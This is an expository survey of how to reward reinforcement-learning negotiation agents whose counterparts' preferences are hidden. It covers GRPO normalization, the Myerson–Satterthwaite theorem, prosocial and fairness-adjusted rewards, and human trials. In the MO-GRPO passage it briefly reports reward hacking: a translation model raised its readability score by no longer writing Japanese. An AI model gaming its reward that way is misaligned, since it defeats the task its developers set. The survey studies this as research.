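# Rewarding negotiation agents when the counterpart's preferences are hidden

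## What is hidden in a negotiation and where it enters the reward

Automated negotiation is the study of computer programs that bargain with each other or with people over prices, contract terms or the division of goods. Such a program is called a negotiation agent, and the other party is its counterpart. An agent normally knows what its own side wants but little about what the counterpart wants. This makes it hard to design a reward when researchers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The obvious rewards, such as the fairness of a deal or the share of the available gain that the agent captured, depend on the counterpart's preferences, which the agent cannot observe.

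### Two private limits

A buyer and a seller are haggling over a used bicycle. The buyer will pay up to 100 dollars, the seller will accept 60 dollars or more, and each knows only their own limit, called their reservation price. The prices between 60 and 100 dollars, where both sides gain, form the bargaining range. If the seller's limit were 110 dollars, there would be no bargaining range, and the right outcome would be no deal.

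A party's utility is a number for what an agreement is worth to it, and it is private when the other party cannot see it. For a simple sale, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the buyer's utility as the buyer's limit minus the price and the seller's as the price minus the seller's limit, with zero for both if they fail to agree. If the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60, a price of 90 gives the buyer 10 and the seller 30. The surplus share is the fraction of the bargaining range that one party captures, here a quarter for the buyer and three quarters for the seller. With b for the buyer's limit, s for the seller's and p for the price, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s). The buyer can calculate the numerator but not the denominator, which includes the seller's hidden limit.

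Joint utility, also called social welfare, is the sum of both parties' utilities. In the bicycle sale it is 40 at every price in the range, because changing the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller. It therefore shows whether they traded but not how they split the gain. The Nash product multiplies the two parties' gains over having no deal. It is 300 at a price of 90 and reaches its maximum of 400 at 80, where the gain is split evenly. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea.

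An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Suppose delivering the bicycle would cost the seller 5 dollars and be worth 15 to the buyer. A sale at 80 without delivery gives each party a gain of 20 dollars. A sale at 90 with delivery gives each a gain of 25, so the sale without delivery was not Pareto-optimal. To find the better deal, someone has to discover that delivery is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, but neither party can see both numbers.

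### Paying an agent by a number it never sees

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy is the rule that picks its next move based on what it has observed so far. An episode is one negotiation, from the opening to a deal or a breakdown. The agent often receives only a terminal reward, a single number given when the episode ends. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this, limits how much each update can change the policy.

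*Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) models a negotiation as a partially observable game. The reward depends on the state of the game, which can include both parties' preferences, even those hidden from the agent. The agent's policy depends only on its own observations, so the agent need not be able to compute its own reward.

A simulator, the training program that assigns both parties' preferences, can draw the two limits, tell each party only its own, let them bargain, and then use both limits to calculate the buyer's share of the surplus. The seller's limit is never part of the buyer's input, so it affects the buyer's policy only through the size and direction of the training updates.

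The agent can learn this way which actions earn the most on average against the counterparts it trained with, given what it can observe. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 has two possible final offers, 70 and 96. Half the sellers in training are flexible, with a limit of 60, and half are firm, with a limit of 95, but the buyer cannot tell them apart. An offer of 70 earns 30 from the flexible sellers and nothing from the firm ones, for an average of 15. An offer of 96 always earns 4. Training on profit will settle on 70, which is a bet on the mix of sellers. If the agent then moves to a market where nine sellers in ten are firm, an offer of 70 earns 3 on average while 96 still earns 4, so the unchanged policy is now wrong.

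An agent can improve on a fixed bet if the counterpart's earlier moves reveal its type. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey methods for inferring this, which researchers often call "opponent modelling". But how much a quick concession shows about a seller's limit still depends on which sellers tend to concede quickly.

In Renting's experiments, a network trained against four simple programs, three of which lower their demands on a fixed schedule, did well against them even on randomly generated scenarios it had never met. When Renting repeated the training with entrants from a 2022 negotiation competition added to the mix, results fell sharply against every counterpart, including the simple programs that the network had previously outperformed. Renting suspects that the network, which received the latest offers and some frequency counts instead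 of the full history, had little ability to learn what kind of counterpart it faced. Bergemann and colleagues instead trained against a single language model, GPT-4.1, on the grounds that a fixed counterpart keeps the reward stable. They also tested the trained agent against o3-mini, which it had not met in training.

### Goal, scale and yardstick

The hidden quantity can be used in three ways, and the harm from not knowing it depends on the use. It can be part of the goal, as when the reward is joint utility or a measure of fairness, and then a different value for the counterpart's utility changes which agreement is best. It can set the scale of the reward, as in surplus share, where the seller's limit only determines what the buyer's profit is divided by. Or researchers can use it after training to score finished negotiations.

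Using the counterpart's hidden limit only for evaluation does no harm to the policy, since the agent may have trained on something else. Evaluators need both sides' limits to distinguish a failure to close a good deal from a sensible refusal of a bad one, and to know whether a profit of 4 dollars is a tenth of the range between the limits or four fifths of it. A simulator records both limits, but someone has to elicit them from real buyers and sellers.

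The scale doesn't affect how outcomes rank within one negotiation, because a lower price is better for the buyer whatever the seller's limit. But it does affect which offer is best across negotiations. The buyer in the earlier example chooses between offering 70 and 96, with equal numbers of flexible and firm sellers. Offering 70 captures three quarters of the range from a flexible seller and nothing from a firm one, an average share of 0.375. Offering 96 captures a tenth of the range from a flexible seller and four fifths from a firm one, an average of 0.45. The buyer should therefore offer 96 if trained on surplus share, but 70 if trained on profit.

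Whether this difference survives training depends on the algorithm. Bergemann and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. PPO relies on a second network, typically about as large as the agent, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The agent attempts the same scenario several times, and each attempt receives a group-normalized reward:

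(reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose the bicycle buyer makes four attempts against the same seller, buying at 90, 80 and 70 and failing to agree once. The profits are 10, 20, 30 and 0, with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 11.2, so the group-normalized rewards are −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and −1.34. If the simulator rewards surplus share instead, the raw rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, but the normalized rewards are the same because normalization cancels the hidden width of the range. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, proves that multiplying all rewards in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, does not change the GRPO value of any attempt.

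This makes surplus share a less informative reward than it looks, at least under GRPO when it is the only reward term. For the two-offer buyer, offering 70 earns more against a flexible seller and offering 96 earns more against a firm one. For a given mix of attempts, the normalization scales both reward gaps to the same size, so with equal numbers of each seller the two effects cancel and the agent has no reason to favor either offer. In this example, the update depends on how many scenarios favor each offer, not on the dollars or shares at stake. The normalization can also exaggerate tiny differences. *ViRA* gives the example of twelve attempts where eleven earn the same reward and one earns slightly less. The lower one gets a normalized reward of −3.32 however small the difference, so a buyer that paid one cent too much would score the same as one that lost the deal.

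The cancellation requires all attempts in the group to share the same two limits. The reward must also have no other terms, because a bonus for well-formed messages, for example, stays the same size when the surplus share is rescaled. Finally, the algorithm must divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard cases. For rewards of 1 or 0, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that a small improvement at success rate p has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Without the division, the hidden denominator matters again, and a buyer trained on plain profit would learn mostly from expensive items.

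### Why choices do not reveal the size of a utility

When the goal includes the counterpart's utility, that hidden utility does not cancel out. A designer can replace it in the reward or score with another quantity, called a proxy. One common proxy is an estimate based on what the counterpart offers and accepts, but even with more data, such an estimate cannot fully recover the hidden utility.

Suppose agreement A is worth 9 to the agent and 2 to the counterpart, agreement B is worth 5 to each, and no deal is worth 0 to both. The counterpart's choices can show that it prefers B to A. If it also faces risky choices, they can show more, for example that it is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of B and otherwise no deal, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. But doubling all of the counterpart's numbers would leave every choice it makes the same. A would be worth 4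 to it and B would be worth 10, and 0.4 × 10 = 4. Trockel, in *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?*, states the general point that Nash's model of bargaining fixes each player's payoffs only up to an affine transformation, that is, up to the choice of a unit and a zero point.

For joint utility the unit decides the outcome:

| Measure | A | B | Better agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original scale | 9 + 2 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 | A |
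| Sum, counterpart's scale doubled | 9 + 4 = 13 | 5 + 10 = 15 | B |
| Nash product, original scale | 9 × 2 = 18 | 5 × 5 = 25 | B |
| Nash product, counterpart's scale doubled | 9 × 4 = 36 | 5 × 10 = 50 | B |

The sum becomes higher for B than for A once the counterpart's numbers are scaled up by more than a third. The Nash product is higher for B on any scale, because a change of unit multiplies the product for every agreement by the same factor. But it must be calculated from gains over no deal. If the counterpart's numbers were 12 for A, 15 for B and 10 for no deal, its gains would again be 2 and 5, but someone who forgot to subtract the 10 would get products of 108 and 75 and choose A. So a designer who uses the Nash product doesn't need to know the counterpart's unit, but still needs to know what the counterpart gets if talks fail, which is often just as private.

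In the bicycle sale, dollars supply a common unit, provided that a dollar matters equally to both parties. When a deal involves no money, a simulator has to set the unit by convention. One natural convention gives each party's best agreement a value of 1. Under this convention, the sum is 1.4 for A and about 1.56 for B, which reverses the original ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of unit and not only on the parties' preferences.

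The same problem arises for any reward that adds up several terms. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary GRPO, which adds the terms before normalizing, favors whichever term varies most. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. One model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese altogether. Their remedy is to normalize each term separately within the group before adding. In a joint-utility reward, this would replace the counterpart's unit with the spread of outcomes that the agent happens to produce. If A and B are the only options, the remedy fails because the agent's preference for A and the counterpart's preference for B cancel after separate normalization, so every attempt scores zero.

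### The deals that private information rules out

Even an agent with a well-chosen reward may not be able to close every deal that would benefit both sides. The classic result is the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, from Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. It concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

- Each party knows its own valuation of the object and has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two valuations are independent.
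- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties are risk neutral and value money linearly.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money, and each party, knowing its own valuation, expects at least not to lose by taking part.

Then no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither party could expect to gain by switching to another strategy. This holds whatever the rules, from a single sealed offer to a long exchange of messages, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both parties report their valuations truthfully to a go-between.

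The reason is that a seller can hope for a better price by overstating its limit, and a buyer by understating its own. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) restates the argument in terms of payments that remove this temptation. If trade is to happen whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, each party's expected gain has to equal the whole expected gain from trade, plus or minus a constant. If both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gain from trade is 1/6. Giving each party that amount takes 2/6, so the remaining 1/6 has to come from an outside subsidy, the same amount that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

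Without the subsidy, the best any procedure can do in this uniform case is to trade when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That loses about 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but only about 16 percent of the total gain, because the lost deals are those with the smallest gains. A simple game achieves this optimum. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. On a scale of 0 to 100, a seller who values the object at 50 will ask for about 58, and a buyer who values it at 70 will bid 55. They don't trade, so they miss a gain of 20 even though neither has made a mistake.

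For trained agents, this means that a missed deal inside the bargaining range is not by itself evidence of bad training. If both sides pursue their own interests and hide their limits, they will miss some deals even when they bargain well. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for the gains that even their strongest models leave unrealized. An agent that must reach every worthwhile deal has to give something up, usually its own surplus, by conceding until the counterpart accepts. Two agents built to reveal their limits truthfully could also close every deal, but a counterpart that misreports its own limit could easily exploit either one. Because the theorem describes equilibrium play, it does not set a ceiling for every experiment. An agent trained against one fixed program, for example, may face a counterpart that does not play an equilibrium strategy.

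The impossibility also depends on the other conditions. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between, the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" achieves every worthwhile trade. This counterexample, from Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves, is relevant to simulators that draw preferences from a short list. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is linear in money and find that efficient trade is possible if utility does not respond too strongly to private information. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion can also make it possible. Where the impossibility does hold, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the loss need not exceed half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

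Fully efficient trade is possible in some negotiations over several items but not in others. Figueroa and Skreta study two different assets, either of which can change hands, and find that efficiency depends on who owns what at the start. If one party owns both, fully efficient trade is possible when the assets are substitutes and impossible when they are complements (worth more together than apart). If each party owns one, the reverse holds. Complements then make efficiency possible because each side will pay more to complete the pair than the other needs for giving up a single asset.

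## Contract negotiators trained by a simulator that knows both sides' payoffs

The simplest reward that includes the counterpart's utility is joint utility. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used it for two agents that divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, each with hidden values for the items. The paper compared these "prosocial" agents with selfish agents, which received only their own payoff. When the agents could send each other strings of symbols with no preset meaning, prosocial pairs reached 99 percent of the highest possible joint utility. Selfish pairs reached 75 percent, no better than the 77 percent they reached without communication. But prosocial pairs also reached 95 percent without communication, so high joint utility does not prove that the agents bargained, since one agent may take everything that has some value to it.

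### The contract task

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) uses a different task and a different prosocial reward. Two parties decide which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each party has a private value for every clause, a nonzero whole number between −12 and 12. A party's positive values add up to 12 and its negative values to −12, so its best contract is worth 12 points and its worst −12. The agents are small recurrent networks, rather than the language models researchers now use. An offer is a string of six bits, with 1 to include a clause and 0 to exclude it. The parties take turns making offers, and they have a deal when one repeats the offer it has just received. The negotiation fails after 30 offers without a deal.

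At each turn, an agent observes its own six values, the counterpart's latest offer, its own previous offer, the turn number and a label for which of the two agents it is, but never the counterpart's values. The network outputs only how many bits of the counterpart's offer to change. A fixed rule then changes the bits that raise the agent's own score most or, if no change helps, lower it least. Sunder and colleagues trained two agents together, with shared weights, by having them negotiate with each other for 500,000 episodes. They used REINFORCE, comparing each terminal reward with a running average of earlier ones.

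The two rewards differ in one condition:

- **Selfish:** the agent's own score from the contract, or −0.5 if there is no deal.
- **Prosocial:** the agent's own score if the deal is "optimal", and −0.5 for any other deal or for no deal. An optimal deal is Pareto-optimal and gives both parties a positive score.

The counterpart's utility therefore enters the prosocial reward only as a yes-or-no test. Because there are only 64 possible contracts, the simulator can run the test by scoring all of them for both parties. The test needs only the counterpart's ranking of the contracts and which of them give it a positive score. It doesn't need a common unit for the two parties' utilities, unlike the sum used by Cao and colleagues. But the prosocial agent gains nothing from a larger score for the counterpart, so among the optimal contracts it still earns the most from the one that is best for itself.

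One recorded negotiation illustrates the test. Party A valued the six clauses at −6, 12, −1, −1, −3 and −1, and party B valued them at −2, −6, −1, −1, −2 and 12. The best compromise includes only clauses two and six, which gives A 11 points and B 6. Two prosocial agents signed a contract that also included clause four, which takes a point from each of them, so the simulator gave both a reward of −0.5. A had opened with the better contract. B's network then called for two changes, though only one could help B, and the rule picked the harmless-looking clause four as the second.

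The −0.5 reward for failing to agree also affects selfish agents. Sunder and colleagues report scores as fractions of 12. If the rewards used the same scale, failing to agree was as bad as losing six points, so a selfish agent was better off signing a contract that lost it five points than signing none.

### Partners and strangers

Each agent in the study has a two-letter name, with the first letter for its own reward and the second for its training partner's. SP, for example, is a selfish agent that trained with a prosocial partner. The results come from 30,000 test negotiations per pairing. If every negotiation ended in the best possible deal, the two parties would average 0.70 each.

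| Agent A | Agent B | Trained together | Deals | Optimal deals | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | PP | yes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SS | SS | yes | 88.3% | 74.9% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| SP | PS | yes | 91.9% | 86.7% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| SS | SP | no | 59.0% | 55.8% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SS | PS | no | 93.0% | 69.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SS | PP | no | 90.0% | 69.8% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
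| SP | PP | no | 90.4% | 64.3% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| PS | PP | no | 98.0% | 62.6% | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Among agents that trained together, the prosocial pair had the highest joint utility, but the mixed pair reached optimal deals most often. Sunder and colleagues explain that prosocial agents sometimes offer clauses that harm their own side, and that a selfish partner refuses those that harm both sides. Even in the selfish pair, one agent learned to give way, because two stubborn agents would never agree.

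The results are much worse between strangers. PS and PP were both rewarded only for optimal deals, and they almost always reached agreement when paired, yet more than a third of their deals were not optimal. Every pair of strangers also did worse on this measure than a baseline with no learning. In the baseline, each party names its ideal contract and they sign the clauses that appear in both, which gave optimal deals in 70.4 percent of negotiations. The prosocial reward seems to have taught agents more about coordinating with one familiar partner than about working out what a stranger wants.

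Sunder and colleagues then trained a "meta agent" to choose, at every turn, which of the four agents' offers to send. Its reward was joint utility, so here the reward did include the counterpart's score. The two parties' scores were comparable because every party's best contract is worth 12 points. The meta agent trained against all four agents and reached optimal deals with each of them in 73 to 81 percent of negotiations, but it did not learn to tell them apart. It followed the same sequence against all of them, starting with selfish offers from SP and moving to PS and PP if the negotiation ran long, and it never used SS.

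In the last test, 38 colleagues of the researchers negotiated three times with each of the five agents. The selfish agents reached a deal in 72 to 74 percent of these negotiations and the prosocial ones in 87 to 93 percent. SS and SP outscored the person in most of their deals, while people more often outscored PP and PS. The meta agent and the people were almost even, with 47 and 45 percent of wins, which Sunder and colleagues take as a sign that the agent behaves like a human.

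Selfish training looks less useful when judged by average scores than by wins. All five agents averaged between 0.57 and 0.61, while the people averaged 0.62 against PP and 0.39 against SP, so selfish training mostly lowered the other side's score. The win percentages seem to cover only completed deals. If the average scores do too, the prosocial agents earned more per negotiation than the selfish ones when breakdowns are counted as zero. The payment scheme may have contributed to the breakdowns. People received a bonus for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had little reason to accept a deal that left them behind.

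### Nash bargaining with a guess at the other side's values

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) gave the agent a way to estimate the hidden values while it negotiates. The paper used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values that make the whole pool worth 10 points to them. Both get nothing if they don't agree within ten turns, so the Nash product is one player's points times the other's.

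Both players' payoffs enter the training at two levels. At the outer level, the program builds up a pool of agents, each trained against a mix of earlier ones. After each round, the simulator has the agents play each other and records both sides' average payoffs in a table. One way to choose the next mix is to find the probabilities x over pairs of agents that maximize

log(u₁(x) − d₁) + log(u₂(x) − d₂)

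where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' expected payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without a deal. The logarithm turns the Nash product into a sum with the same best solution. It also removes false peaks, so a program can climb to the maximum in small steps. A point for the player with the smaller gain counts for more in each step. In Colored Trails, a trading game for three players, rules based on Nash bargaining took five of the top six places for how close the resulting agents came to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

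At the inner level, the agent searches before each move by simulating 300 continuations of the game and favoring moves that led to good results. An ordinary search would score a move by the agent's own points. Li and colleagues also tried scoring it by the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' points, so a split of 6 and 7 counts as 42 and a split of 9 and 3 as 27. In the trials with people, the two agents built for cooperation and fairness used the Nash product in this search, but not to choose the mix of training counterparts.

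To calculate this product during play, the agent needs the counterpart's hidden item values. A separate network, the generative model, uses the agent's own values and the offers so far to estimate a probability for each possible value of each item type. During training, the simulator supplies the true values as the correct answers. During play, the agent draws a set of values from the network's output, adjusts it so that the pool is worth 10, and simulates the rest of the game as if the guess were right. It also updates its beliefs about which of the trained policies the counterpart is following. In tests against three fixed programs, the learned model was at first about as useful as random guessing, but it eventually performed about as well as the exact probabilities. When the goal is the Nash product, a wrong guess can mislead the agent about the best deal as well as about the counterpart's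 next move.

Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents and chose five for the trials with people. Two were the most competitive of the search agents, one was the most cooperative, and one was the fairest, meaning it had the smallest payoff gaps against the other programs. The fifth had learned by playing against itself, without search. In the trials, 129 people played against the agents and 217 played against each other, and all were paid 10 cents a point.

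| Agent | Person's average points | Agent's average points | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93 points, and only the fair agent came close to that level of joint utility. It also had the highest Nash product of the five agents, 44.2, compared with about 48 for two people who each earn the human average. The fair agent was selected for even splits with other programs, but with people it achieved these scores by giving more away. It earned half a point less than the self-play agent and finished 1.4 points behind its counterparts, the widest gap of the five.

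These averages leave out games that exceeded the two-minute limit, which were about 15 percent of games with agents and 6 percent of games between people. The agents paused for about ten seconds before each move, which may explain part of the difference.

Other researchers have used the Nash solution without training a negotiator on it. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, steer a generative model toward divisions with a high Nash product and reach 88.7 percent of the best possible value on Deal or No Deal. Their model takes both sides' preferences and fallback options as input and outputs a division in one step, so it is closer to a mediator briefed by both sides than to a negotiator. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses the Nash solution only to score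 finished deals by their distance from it. That distance, unlike the solution itself, depends on the units of both parties' utilities.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Two companies that train their agents separately may choose different objectives, one the sum of payoffs and the other an even split. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that such agents can fail to agree even when both know each other's payoffs exactly. They call a formula for ranking outcomes by both sides' payoffs a welfare function. Their simplest example is a repeated game with two options, B and S:

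| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks B** | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| **Player 1 picks S** | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

B has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, but S is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash product is 4 for either option, and the players can raise it to 4.5 by tossing a coin that both can see to choose between them, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three choices are defensible. But if one agent always plays B to maximize the sum and the other always plays S because it is more equal, both get zero in every round. Neither is cheating, since neither profits from the mismatch.

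Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning algorithms in four games. One, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's moves change what its counterpart learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes a counterpart that deviates. The agents fully knew each other's rewards. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated as well as agents that had trained together. In the two games with several reasonable outcomes, separate training reduced cooperation slightly if the agents had the same welfare function and severely if they had different ones.

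One of these games takes place on a grid, where the players can pick up one kind of coin only together and another kind only alone. Always taking the joint coins maximizes the players' total payoff but favors one of them. Under a welfare function that penalizes inequality, the other player also takes some coins alone. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximized the total and 0.95 when both penalized inequality. When the two agents used different standards, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the standards swapped. A plausible reason is that players clash when each holds the standard that favors itself and cooperate when each holds the one that favors the other.

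The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow more than one welfare function. The agent starts with one function from a list. If the counterpart's moves fit another function on the list, the agent treats this as a disagreement rather than cheating and picks again at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of the functions. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, making one player adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the player, and making both adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the simpler B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

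However, an agent that accepts either standard can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on. This gives each company a reason to train a stubborn agent, and if they all do, the original failure returns. Stastny and colleagues show that this tradeoff between robust cooperation and exploitability remains even if agents can exchange reliable messages.

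The remedy also requires an agent to know its counterpart's rewards during play, which Stastny and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Without that knowledge, the agent has difficulty telling whether the counterpart has a different standard of fairness, has unusual preferences, or is just greedy. Even with it, the original tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished a counterpart for moves that served an impartial welfare function.

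The method in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) needs the counterpart's rewards only during training. In one of the paper's games, two language models divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player sees only their own hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, make their claims at the same time, and then see each other's hands before the next round. Models trained on their own reward learned to claim everything and earned 27.5 points each per round. Models trained on joint utility earned 49.9 each when paired with each other, close to the highest possible average of 50, but only 17.5 against a greedy model, which earned 50.6.

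Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the training update that depends on both players' results. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the term reinforces moves that help the counterpart, and if it has done worse, the term discourages them. The resulting models earned 41.6 points with each other and 26.2 against a greedy model, which got 30.0. A new model trained to beat one of them learned to cooperate instead. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The players also met repeatedly and saw each other's private hands after every round, which a one-off contract negotiation doesn't allow.

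## A dialogue agent with a fairness-adjusted reward, tested on people

The contract agents exchanged strings of bits and bargained mostly with other programs. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to bargain in English and evaluated them in 583 conversations with people. These agents were also small recurrent networks, and the paper left large language models for later work. It compared two remedies for greedy bargaining: adding the counterpart's points to the reward, or keeping a selfish reward and training against a tougher counterpart. Only the first remedy requires the counterpart's hidden values.

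### Learning from people who usually agree

The agents play the original version of Deal or No Deal, the 10-point game of dividing books, hats and balls, which Lewis and colleagues published in 2017. The players negotiate by chat, then each enters the division they think they agreed on. The dataset has 5,808 conversations between people, averaging 6.6 turns, and nearly 80 percent end in a deal.

Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the human conversations. They then used REINFORCE to train one copy of this imitator, the agent, to increase its own points in negotiations against a second copy that stayed fixed. Because the dataset contains few failed negotiations, the fixed imitator agrees to almost anything. In one conversation the pool was two books, one hat and three balls. The imitator offered the agent the balls and one book, which would have given each side 7 points.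 The agent asked for the balls and the hat instead, and the imitator accepted. The agent got 8 points and the imitator 0, because the hat was worth 7 to the imitator and the books were worth nothing. The agent's reward included the point it gained but ignored the seven its counterpart lost.

The agent did much worse with people than with the imitator, because people often preferred to leave with nothing. Two copies of the trained agent also got stuck when negotiating with each other. In one conversation, one copy could have taken two hats and the other copy two balls, for 6 points each, with only a book left to assign. They argued over the book until they ran out of turns.

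### A reward that subtracts the gap

For their fairer reward, Chawla and colleagues borrowed a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, because pure self-interest did not explain how people behave. With x for the agent's points and y for the counterpart's, the reward is

x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The coefficient a sets the penalty for getting less than the counterpart, and b sets the penalty for getting more. Fehr and Schmidt required b to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than a.

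With b = 0.5, a split of 8 to 4 gives the agent a reward of 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6, the same as a split of 6 to 6. If an agent that is ahead transfers one point to its counterpart, its own score falls by 1 and the gap narrows by 2, so its reward stays the same. With a larger b, the transfer raises its reward. Chawla and colleagues trained agents with two settings, a = b = 0 ("selfish") and a = b = 0.75 ("fair"). They also describe a setting with b = −1, outside Fehr and Schmidt's limits, which would increase the agent's reward for every point of its lead.

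| Agent's points | Counterpart's points | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | −0.5 |

The fair reward differs from joint utility, the reward of the plain prosocial agents. While the agent is ahead, the fair reward equals 0.25x + 0.75y, where x is the agent's score and y is the counterpart's, so a point for the counterpart counts three times as much as a point for the agent. Once the agent is behind, the reward equals 1.75x − 0.75y, and every point for the counterpart lowers it. A deal that gives the agent 7 points and the counterpart 10 therefore earns a lower reward than a deal of 5 and 5, although both sides score higher in it, and a deal of 4 and 10 earns a lower reward than no deal.

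The formula also subtracts one party's points from the other's, so both must be scored in the same unit. The game ensures this by making every pool worth 10 points to each party. If the counterpart's point values were doubled, a deal scored as 6 and 6 would be scored as 6 and 12, and the fair reward would fall from 6 to 1.5.

The simulator can compute this reward during training because each scenario in the dataset includes both players' values. In a conversation with a person, the agent has only its own values and the messages, so any fairness in its behavior has to come from what it learned in training.

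Those habits can lead to poor deals. In one conversation from the study, a person offered a fair-reward agent the two balls and one of the three books, and kept two books and the hat. The agent agreed at once. It got 4 points and the person got 8, for a fair reward of 1. The books were worth nothing to the person, so if the agent had asked for all three, each side would have had 8 points and the fair reward would have been 8.

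### Six agents and 583 conversations

The other remedy trains the agent on negotiations that fail. Chawla and colleagues ended any practice conversation that reached 20 messages and gave both sides 0 points. Conversations with a stubborn counterpart reach that limit, but those with a counterpart that agrees to everything rarely do.

They first trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the imitator. The selfish one, called the standard agent below, reproduces the method of Lewis and colleagues. They then trained four more agents, one for each combination of reward (selfish or fair) and fixed counterpart (the first selfish agent or the first fair agent). The most important of the four, called the hard-trained agent below, has a selfish reward and practiced against the standard agent. Each agent had about 16,000 practice negotiations.

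The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each negotiated once, with a randomly assigned agent. They received about $2 for ten minutes and entered a lottery for 15 prizes of $10, with better odds for better results and more effort. In about 30 percent of the conversations, the two sides entered different divisions at the end, mostly by mistake. The researchers read these conversations and corrected the record by hand, or discarded the few in which the agreed deal was unclear.

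| Reward | Trained against | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal | Agent's points, deals only | Person's points, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator (standard agent) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 6.96 | 5.86 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 6.88 | 6.07 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent (hard-trained agent) | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 6.54 | 6.85 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 6.32 | 6.03 |
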